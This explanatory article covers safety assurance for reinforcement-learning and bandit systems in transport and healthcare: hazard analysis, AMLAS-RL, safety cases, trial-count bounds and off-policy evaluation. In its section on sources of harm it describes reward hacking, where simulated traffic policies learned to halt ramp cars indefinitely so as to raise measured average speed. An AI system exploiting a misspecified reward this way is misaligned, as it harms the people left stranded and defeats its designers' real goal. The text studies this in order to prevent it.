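# Safety and assurance of reinforcement-learning and bandit systems in transport and healthcare

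## What these systems decide and how they can cause harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Engineers give the program a set of actions and a number, the reward, that rises when things go well. Over many trials, the program learns which actions tend to bring a high reward in different circumstances. Transport agencies and health programmes have applied the method to decisions that recur often and have measurable results, such as how long to hold a green light, what speed limit to post, which patient to call and whether to send a reminder. Many of these decisions are trivial on their own, but they become a safety matter because one learned rule makes all of them, and a fault in the rule repeats until somebody notices.

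### One traffic signal

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of learned signal control, describes signal control at a junction as a loop. At each time step the controller receives a *state*, a numerical description of the junction, most often the number of vehicles queuing in each lane. It then takes an *action*, typically choosing which movements get green next and for how long. Traffic responds, and the junction enters a new state. This *transition* is uncertain because the same green phase may clear a queue one time and leave half of it the next. The controller then receives a *reward*, such as the negative of the queue length, so that shorter queues score higher. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to the action, and learning means adjusting the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

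The adding-up needs care, because clearing one junction now may congest another a minute later. A controller that looked only at the next reward would miss this. Designers therefore train for the expected discounted reward, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, write for each of their speed-limit controllers in essentially this form:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

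Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the ways traffic could unfold under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 90% at $\gamma=0.99$. A low $\gamma$ can therefore produce a policy that neglects a slowly building queue.

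### One health message

Some problems can be handled by a simpler learner called a bandit, which repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives only the result of the one it picked. A contextual bandit is also given some facts about the case before it picks. According to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), contextual bandits are the most common online learners in digital health trials.

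Oralytics, a programme for people at risk of dental disease, is a well-documented example. Each participant gets a toothbrush with sensors and a phone app, and an algorithm chooses twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, report on a trial with 79 participants, each followed for 70 days, or 140 decisions per person. The algorithm bases each decision on the time of day, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they have had, and whether they opened the app the day before. If it sends a prompt, researchers cannot observe how that person would have brushed without one.

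The reward is the brushing quality that follows, minus a penalty. The penalty applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt to somebody who has already had many, and it is a proxy for the annoyance that makes later prompts less effective. A plain bandit does not account for such delayed effects, so including them in the reward brings the system closer to the full reinforcement learning used for the traffic signal.

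### Why a learner must explore

Suppose the first prompt happens to arrive on an evening when the participant is too tired to brush. A "greedy" learner, which always takes the action with the best record so far, will then stop sending prompts and never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that the greedy rule fails because the best action can look bad after its first trial and never get a second. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the difficulty to how the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes, so that gathering information competes with earning reward. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn its effect, when another looks better on current evidence.

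Regret measures the price of learning. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) defines it for one round as the mean reward of the best action minus the expected reward actually obtained. Summed over $T$ rounds,

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mathbb{E}[r_t]\right)$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best action. (In a contextual bandit, $\mu^{*}$ varies with the facts of the case.) The greedy rule generally has regret that grows in proportion to $T$: stuck on the wrong action, it pays the same loss at every step. Exploring at a constant rate also makes regret grow in proportion to $T$, as *Online Learning* (2018) explains, because the random picks never stop. The remedy is to explore less as evidence builds up. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a schedule under which regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, leaving aside a logarithmic factor, so that a thousand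 times as many decisions bring about a hundred times the regret.

However, regret is an incomplete measure of safety. It reflects only what the reward measures, and one severe injury can have little effect on a sum over thousands of ordinary outcomes.

### Systems in use

The best-documented system used on roads posts variable speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along Interstate 24 near Nashville. It made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, starting in March 2024. On the same road in November 2022, researchers tested learned controllers on 100 vehicles to smooth stop-and-go traffic. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this the largest trial of its kind. Ride-hailing companies have also used reinforcement learning to dispatch cars.

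Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed a learned traffic signal. The company VivaCity, however, says its first signal in Greater Manchester went live in early 2020, and its Highways News article, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, identifies the method as reinforcement learning. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme, says the Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years and cites a 23% cut in journey times at one junction in Salford. In Cambridge, the same product gave motor traffic similar journey times to a freshly recalibrated conventional system, but was better at detecting pedestrians and cyclists. Such gains depend heavily on how good the baseline policy was, meaning the existing practice used for comparison.

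In healthcare, SAHELI ranks mothers in India for phone calls from health workers. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has reached more than 350,000 mothers. Trials other than Oralytics have used online learners to encourage people to exercise, take their medicines and stop smoking. The AI Clinician, a research policy learned from intensive-care records, recommends doses for patients with sepsis.

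### Three choices that set the risk

Designers choose whether the policy keeps learning after release. A frozen policy, which medical regulators call locked, does not change in use. The Interstate 24 policy learned in a simulator, and the Manchester signals also trained in simulation before going live, as the region's transport authority told CiTTi Magazine in *Green means go*. Engineers can test a frozen policy before release in exactly the form the public will get. An online learning policy updates from the results of its own decisions, as the Oralytics algorithm did every Sunday. A trial of such a system tests the learning method, and a second run with other participants could produce a different policy. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) say in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that one can validate an online algorithm only after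 the trial is over.

The policy may also advise a person or act directly. The AI Clinician proposes a dose to a doctor, who can refuse it. On Interstate 24, each of the 67 gantries can change every 30 seconds, or about 193,000 decisions a day, far too many for an operator to approve individually. Advising a person is a safeguard only if that person can tell when the advice is wrong. SAHELI sends each health worker a list of mothers to call. The worker brings judgement and sympathy to the call, but has little means of noticing who is missing from the list.

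Finally, a decision may affect one case or many. An unwelcome toothbrushing prompt bothers one person, but a traffic signal that releases a platoon of cars also affects traffic at the next junction. In SAHELI, the number of weekly calls is fixed, so calling one mother means not calling another. Online learning can also spread effects between people. Oralytics fitted a single model to all participants' data, so corrupted records from one toothbrush could have altered everyone's prompts. The software therefore kept malformed data out of the model's updates.

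### Sources of harm

A reward can omit something that matters. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp, some of them driven by a learned policy. The aim was short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp stayed stuck. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a similar simulation, the car stops indefinitely. Of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tried in traffic, epidemic, blood-glucose and video-game simulations, five led to worse results on the true objective. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks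 grew, so a test on a smaller network would have given little warning.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes an algorithm that learns a correction to the reward from an evaluator's preferences between runs of the learned policy and runs of a reference policy. The algorithm outperformed the alternatives on Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, but the preferences were simulated. Real evaluators would have to notice problems such as the queue on the ramp for their preferences to correct the reward.

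Exploration does harm of its own, since some people receive an action that looks worse on current evidence. In Oralytics, too many prompts could burden participants until they dropped out, and too few would deprive them of the benefit. How bad this gets depends on which actions are in the random set. Take a system that picks at random in 5% of 10,000 decisions, a total close to the 11,060 scheduled in the Oralytics trial. It makes 500 random choices on average. If it draws evenly from $K$ actions, and action $a$ is worse than the best one by $\Delta_a$, the expected loss from those draws is

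$$500\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a}\Delta_a$$

If a system makes 500 random choices between sending a reminder and not sending one, about 250 land on the worse action, resulting in a needless notification or a missed nudge. If it instead chooses among five doses of a drug, one of which injures one patient in twenty, about 100 patients receive that dose by chance and about five are injured. Removing that dose from the set prevents those five injuries, even though the system still makes 500 random choices, about 125 for each remaining dose, at the same 5% exploration rate. Trella and colleagues note that where an action can have side effects, as with a drug, the patient's current state restricts which actions are available. When their own software could not build a schedule, it sent each toothbrushing reminder with probability one half, a fallback that is acceptable for reminders but would be indefensible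 for drug doses.

A simulator or dataset may differ from the real setting. Chen and colleagues cite a count in which 62% of studies of learned traffic-signal control used artificial road networks and traffic flows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less average delay than well-tuned conventional control, but at one simulated junction. It lists limited testing under varying demand among the obstacles to field use. Zhang and colleagues compared simulated sensor readings for Interstate 24 with readings from the road, and found that the two sets differed more from each other than readings within either set did.

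Records of past decisions can mislead a system when they omit something that affected both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% among mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones, judging severity by signs they don't record. The records then show 33 deaths among the 100 treated patients and 18 among the 100 untreated. A policy trained on them would learn to withhold the drug, even though it helps both groups. More records of the same kind would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

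When sensors fail, even a sound policy acts on a false state. Road-surface detectors wear out, radar and video lose accuracy in bad weather, and video also does poorly at night. The direction of the error also matters. The engineers of SURTRAC, an adaptive signal system that does not use reinforcement learning, worked to prevent undercounted queues but accepted overcounts, which only give the junction more time than it needs. Faults later in the system can look much the same to the person affected. In Oralytics, a central program once timed out before all the schedules had arrived and sent blank ones to some participants' phones. The learning software was working properly, and clinical staff found the fault on a dashboard.

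Conditions also change after release. Greater Manchester's first learned traffic signal went live shortly before the pandemic, when people avoided public transport and more people cycled. A policy frozen before such a shift keeps its old priorities until engineers retrain it. An online learner can adapt, but if it has almost stopped exploring, it may never retry an action that has since become better. The exploration schedules that keep regret low assume that the best action stays the same.

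An average gain can hide a loss for a subgroup. If a new signal plan saves 900 drivers 10 seconds each but delays 100 pedestrians by a minute each, the average traveller still gains 3 seconds. Researchers who leave pedestrians out of the simulation will miss this trade-off. Chen and colleagues cite a count of 160 papers on learned signals, only one of which accounted for pedestrians. Reporting results separately for those who are worse off is a partial remedy. When Trella and colleagues re-ran their trial in simulation, the shared model produced higher average brushing than individual models, 69.7 against 69.4. At the 25th percentile of participants, the figures were 43.05 and 43.02, a difference well within the simulation's margin of error.

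## From hazards to a safety argument

Testing a policy for safety requires specific conditions that each run either meets or violates. Safety engineers derive these conditions by working backwards from the injury they want to prevent, then use the test results to build an argument that others can check.

### Working back from a loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one method for deriving the conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts together do the wrong thing for the situation. The analysis has four steps.

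1. Analysts list the losses that the people affected would not accept, such as death or injury. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction, but they can prevent the release of radioactive material that the wind would carry.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back.
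3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that create a hazard in a particular context. A command may be missing when the system needs it, or present when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or out of order. It may also stop too soon or last too long.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

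Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a reinforcement-learning system being developed in Canada to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. The losses they listed include injury, death, and loss of comfort and autonomy. One unsafe action is the pump failing to release enough insulin when the patient needs it. Another is giving insulin when blood sugar is already low, which can make a patient lose consciousness. This second error can be restated as a requirement that the pump must not deliver insulin while blood sugar is below a set level. A test can check this once somebody has chosen the level. STPA shows where a limit is needed, but the number has to come from medical or engineering knowledge. Leveson and Thomas leave such figures open in their own examples, one of which requires an aircraft's automatic brake to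 come on within "TBD seconds" of touchdown.

The same aircraft brake illustrates the fourth step. During a skid the brakes pulse, and the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The controller may then treat the aircraft as stationary and stop braking, although no part has broken. Finding such scenarios takes imagination, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step. Rismani and colleagues add a scenario that analysts of conventional systems rarely consider, in which retraining or an update changes the system's behaviour faster than its safeguards change. Analysis of this scenario can wait until the next release if the policy is frozen, but online learning makes it relevant from the first day of operation.

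### Adapting the analysis to a learned policy

The aircraft's brake controller performs one function, so it has its own box in the control diagram. A learned policy may be a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no separate part for avoiding obstacles. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the task instead of the controller. They train one policy on the whole task and then test it on subtasks. Analysts find the subtasks by splitting a mission into phases, grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar, or asking experts.

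The example is a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. Its subtasks are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In the next stage, perturbation testing, engineers disturb the conditions step by step and record where the policy starts to fail. The proposed disturbances include noisy or delayed sensor readings, a partly blocked view, slow motors, fog and wind. For obstacle avoidance, the published tests varied the wind and the arrangement of trees.

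| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

A cluster of three trees in still air reduced the success rate to 90%. In the recorded flight paths, most failures were linked to steering corrections that were too large or too small.

The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy around familiar obstacles in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. They describe 20 flights for each scenario, so the 95% success rate at 4.5 metres per second means that one flight failed. The drone also came closer to an obstacle than the 0.25-metre minimum in still air with a single tree, where every flight counted as a success. Coming too close to an obstacle was the first hazard on their list, but the success rate did not reflect it.

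In the last part of the method, the team used the hazards to revise the training, adding stages with progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. In earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues report that wind training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The testers already knew about wind, so this large improvement gives little evidence about disturbances that nobody thought to include. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario.

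### Six stages of evidence

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, organises the evidence that a learned component meets its requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages, each producing a written part of the overall argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports a total of 34 items of evidence.

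AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | What AMLAS must produce | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses | Nothing |
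| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they match stage 1 | Requirements cover sequences of actions and often coincide with those for the whole system |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The log includes the reward and any separate penalty for safety violations |
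| 5. Verification | Results on data kept apart from development | Tests target dangerous situations and look for policies that earn reward in unwanted ways |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and integration tests | The error log records sequences of states |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a camera system that detects stop signs. Engineers first set how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. From this limit they derive a requirement that the system recognise a stop sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it. They then turn this requirement into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, which the system must also reach in rain, fog and glare. If it fails in fog, they return to an earlier stage and collect more foggy images.

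Unlike an answer about one of those images, a single action by a driving policy usually can't be judged right or wrong by itself. Whether braking now is safe, for example, depends on what the vehicle and everything around it do next. AMLAS-RL therefore sets requirements for whole sequences of actions and replaces datasets with plans for generating experience.

### A simulated vehicle from requirement to evidence

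Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending long in zones that could damage its cargo. In stage 1 they set the three requirements in the table below. The 20-step limit came from a hazard study, which found that about 20 time steps in these zones could put the cargo at substantial risk.

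The reward rises as the vehicle approaches the goal, and falls by 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. After training, the developers ran 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects and judged that the policy met all three requirements. A separate verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| Outcome | Requirement | Developers, random | Verifiers, random | Verifiers, near obstacle |
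|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3, and the example never reaches deployment. The separate verification plan was needed to find these failures, because the policy would have passed if it had been tested only with random trials.

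Even the passing results do not establish that the system meets its requirements. The zone requirement limits the time on each mission, but the team checked only the average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. Reaching the goal in 60.8% of 500 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 57%, which is below the required 60%.

The verifiers also used model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. They built the model from 5,000 trials, and it gave similar results to the random tests. However, the published formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the error is only in the printed formulas, but it shows that formal evidence depends on translating the requirement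 into symbols correctly.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case, often called a safety case, sets out why such results should persuade anyone. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a trustworthy record of facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The vehicle's collision results could form a small case:

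- Claim: when objects are placed at random, the frozen policy hits the obstacle on fewer than 10% of missions.
- Argument: the verifiers worked separately from the developers, their trials placed objects as the real site would, and the simulator reproduces the vehicle's sensors and movement.
- Evidence: the vehicle hit the obstacle in 27 of 500 trials. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 7.4%.

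A reviewer can challenge each line separately. If missions at the real site usually start beside an obstacle, the argument fails even though the evidence is accurate. The relevant evidence is then the 19 collisions in 250 targeted trials, which are consistent with a rate of up to about 11%, above the limit. Larger cases split the main claim into many smaller ones, which engineers often draw as a tree in a standard format, Goal Structuring Notation.

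The safety claim also depends on the policy being frozen. For systems that keep learning, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) proposes a different structure, in which the developer argues that the system is always in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. Every update then needs evidence that it introduced no new hazard. The paper leaves open how to obtain that evidence.

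### What "acceptably safe" can mean

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published SCSC-153B, a set of objectives for assuring autonomous systems. One objective is for developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the vehicle or other platform. Three definitions are common, and a system can meet one but not another.

One definition of "safe enough" is that the system is no worse than current practice, such as a careful driver. This definition is easy to explain, but it carries over the faults of current practice. Lee and colleagues note that the existing systems used for comparison were often never formally certified. Bragg and Habli ask whether it is enough for benefits to outweigh risks, and say a safety argument must also settle whether both are distributed fairly.

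Another definition is a fixed limit, such as collisions on at most 10% of missions. This gives testers a clear target, but somebody has to justify the number. A 10% collision rate may be tolerable for a slow vehicle in an empty yard but would be unacceptable on a public road.

British safety law uses a third test, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The duty holder must keep reducing a risk until the expense and effort of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, training the drone in wind took extra simulation time and cut failures from 45% to 5%, so releasing the earlier policy for windy conditions would be hard to defend even if a fixed limit allowed it.

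### How many trials a rare harm needs

Fixed limits for serious injury are usually far below 10%, and testing runs into a statistical problem. Suppose each trial has the same probability $p$ of harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

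The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 trials, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 trials in which it never occurs. If it occurs once, the developer needs about 474,000 trials. For the drone, 20 successful flights out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. At 4.5 metres per second, where one flight failed, the upper bound is about 22%.

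Trials also have to be independent, and repeated decisions about one person often are not. A drug trial the size of Oralytics would have 79 patients taking 140 doses each, or 11,060 doses in all. If the harm is an allergic reaction, a patient who tolerates the first dose will probably tolerate the rest, so the other 139 doses add little information. If no patient reacts, the trial shows that fewer than about 4% of patients are allergic. Dividing 3 by the number of doses instead of patients would give 0.03%, which is far too low.

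Online learning makes assurance harder because the policy under test keeps changing, weekly in the case of Oralytics. Even if all 79 participants had been enrolled at once, each version would have made only 1,106 decisions, which could at best rule out harm rates above about 1 in 370. Evidence about earlier versions applies to later ones only if the developer can show that updates stay within safe limits. A fixed rule that blocks dangerous actions can help because it stays the same when the policy changes.

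Simulation makes it practical to run 300,000 trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. Hazard analysis can instead reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a harm can arise only in one kind of situation, which occurs on 1 journey in 1,000. If the policy fails in fewer than 1% of those situations, the overall rate is below 1 in 100,000 journeys, and showing this takes only about 300 targeted trials without a failure. This argument holds only if the team knows how often the situation occurs and has missed no other way the harm could arise. Running more of the targeted trials would not correct an error in either.

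### Bias and judgment

Critics of safety arguments object that a team that has to support the claim "this system is safe" will tend to collect evidence in its favour. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern and proposes SAFE-RL, a framework that replaces claims with 17 questions, such as whether the system can detect situations outside its training. Each answer needs supporting evidence or a written justification.

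Two of the framework's developers and an outside expert tried it on their own work with drones and ground vehicles. When asked about unfamiliar situations, one replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this", then assumed that a suitable detector was already on board. The question exposed a gap that a confident claim could have hidden, but it did not prevent the assumption.

The other part of the objection is that the cases rest on judgments about which losses count, which disturbances to test and how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues themselves list setting precise safety measures and justifying data requirements on safety grounds as open problems.

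Defenders reply that these judgments are unavoidable and that an assurance case makes them visible. Lee and colleagues argue that explicit claims, evidence and baselines make risk assessments more consistent and easier to review, and they propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check the assurance cases. Under AMLAS, developers do not see the verification data, and verifiers are told to look for difficult cases with an adversarial mindset.

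The vehicle example supports both sides. The verifiers found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, but, like the developers, they accepted an average as proof that every mission would meet the limit. Readers can spot this mistake only because the requirement and the result were both published. This is a good reason both to write assurance cases and to have people outside the project review them.

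### Use outside simulation

Most published experience of applying these methods to reinforcement learning comes from simulators or design studies. The RL-STPA drone and the AMLAS-RL vehicle exist only in software, although Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their example with a physical robot. They also cite a safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues for a learned component on a real test vehicle, the Quanser QCar. Sivakumar's team applied three of the AMLAS stages after the component had been built. Another team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the research policy for treating sepsis.

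The original AMLAS has been used more in practice. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy says in *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that industries around the world have used the method since 2022, though one of its featured examples, a satellite system for detecting wildfires, began with a simulated mission. The Safety Critical Systems Club reports that several projects have applied its objectives, but does not yet consider them "proven through use".

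The most informative case is a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, which Paterson and colleagues describe as both in clinical trials and in clinical use. Deployment revealed that the tool could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. This hazard was missing from the design-stage analysis, which the team then had to re-examine.

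## Estimating a new policy's effect from past records

Testing an unproven dosing policy on patients would put them at risk, and testing it in simulation shows only how it performs in the simulator. But hospitals have records of thousands of patients whom doctors have treated. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the records, usually current practice, and the *target policy* is the one being evaluated.

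### Reweighting past decisions

*Learning to Call* (2025), a field trial of phone calls carrying maternal-health messages, includes a simple example with one decision per case. One group received each call in a time slot picked at random from seven. The researchers used these calls to evaluate a different policy without running it. That policy learned each person's best slot and then always used it. When a random call fell in the person's best slot, it matched the call the learned policy would have made. This happens one time in seven, so the researchers gave each matching call a weight of seven and every other call a weight of zero. Over 25,109 calls, the learned policy's estimated pick-up rate was 43.6%, slightly below the 44.8% that random timing achieved.

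The same idea works for a sequence of decisions. Let $H$ be one patient's history of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and $R(H)$ its total reward. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of that history is

$$P_\pi(H)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The value of the target policy $\pi_e$ is the average reward over the histories it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by the probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ turns this into an average over the histories that the hospital actually has:

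$$V(\pi_e)=\sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)\,R(H)=\sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}\,R(H)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\,w(H)\,R(H)\,]$$

$$w(H)=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The terms for how patients respond to treatment appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so they cancel. The evaluator therefore needs only the probabilities with which each policy takes each action, not a model of the disease. The importance-sampling estimate is the average of $w(H)R(H)$ over the $N$ records. It is unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many datasets, but the error in any one dataset can be very large.

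### How many records count

Suppose the target policy is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given state) and agrees with the doctors half the time at each of 10 decisions. It matches a whole record with probability $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A matching record gets a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero, so 10,000 records yield about 10 usable ones. Even if all 10 patients survived, the policy's true death rate could be as high as 26%. With 20 decisions, only about one record in a million would match.

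The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted records:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

When all the non-zero weights are equal, as in the example, the effective sample size is the number of matching records. Unequal weights reduce it further. Ten records, one with a weight of 10 and nine with a weight of 1, have an effective sample size of about 3.3.

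Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted how many sepsis patients in real intensive-care records had received exactly the treatment that a learned policy recommended. The policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 matched it. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167. Short records are easier to match, so the patients who matched the learned policy stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients.

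The effective sample size can be small even when decision sequences are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, mainly because doctors seldom prescribed one of the treatments.

The target policy can instead spread its probability over several reasonable actions, so that more records can be used in the estimate. It can also stay close to what clinicians already do, which *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats as a condition for reliable evaluation. Both remedies limit what a developer can find, because old records can help identify the best of the treatments doctors already use but contain no evidence about treatments nobody tried.

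### Trading bias against variance

Suppose that by luck 15 of the 10,000 records match instead of 10, and that 12 of those patients survived. Plain importance sampling then estimates a survival rate of $12\times1{,}024/10{,}000$, or 123%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{W}}=\frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

This gives 12 out of 15, or 80%. The result always lies within the range of the observed outcomes, and its variance is much lower. The estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate. The AI Clinician study used this version to estimate its policy's advantage over doctors.

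In a study of sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues gave survival a reward of 100 and death −100, yet the unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. A weighted estimator gave believable numbers but ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the doctors' own. The patients who had received neither of the two treatments studied were mostly at low risk, and the records held too few untreated, severely ill patients for the weights to correct the imbalance.

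A *direct method* avoids weights by training a model to predict outcomes under the target policy. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common version, predicts the total reward that would follow from each state and action if the target policy made all later decisions. Direct methods use every record and have low variance, but if the model is wrong, more data may not fix it. On the sepsis data, the model's estimate of the learned policy's value was about 70, although even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 for patients with an average length of stay.

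A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_n\left[\hat V(s_n)+w_n\big(r_n-\hat Q(s_n,a_n)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action $a$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted reward for what the target policy would do. Suppose doctors assigned 100 patients to two treatments by coin toss, and the target policy always picks treatment A. The model predicts 80% survival on A, but of the 50 patients who received it, 35 survived instead of the expected 40. Each of these records has a weight of 2, so the correction is $2\times(35-40)/100=-0.10$, which brings the estimate down to 70%. If the model had predicted 70% from the start, the correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. This is the sense of "doubly robust" in *Data-Efficient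 Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016): the estimate is good if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the estimator from bandits to sequences. The calculation works backwards from the last decision:

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

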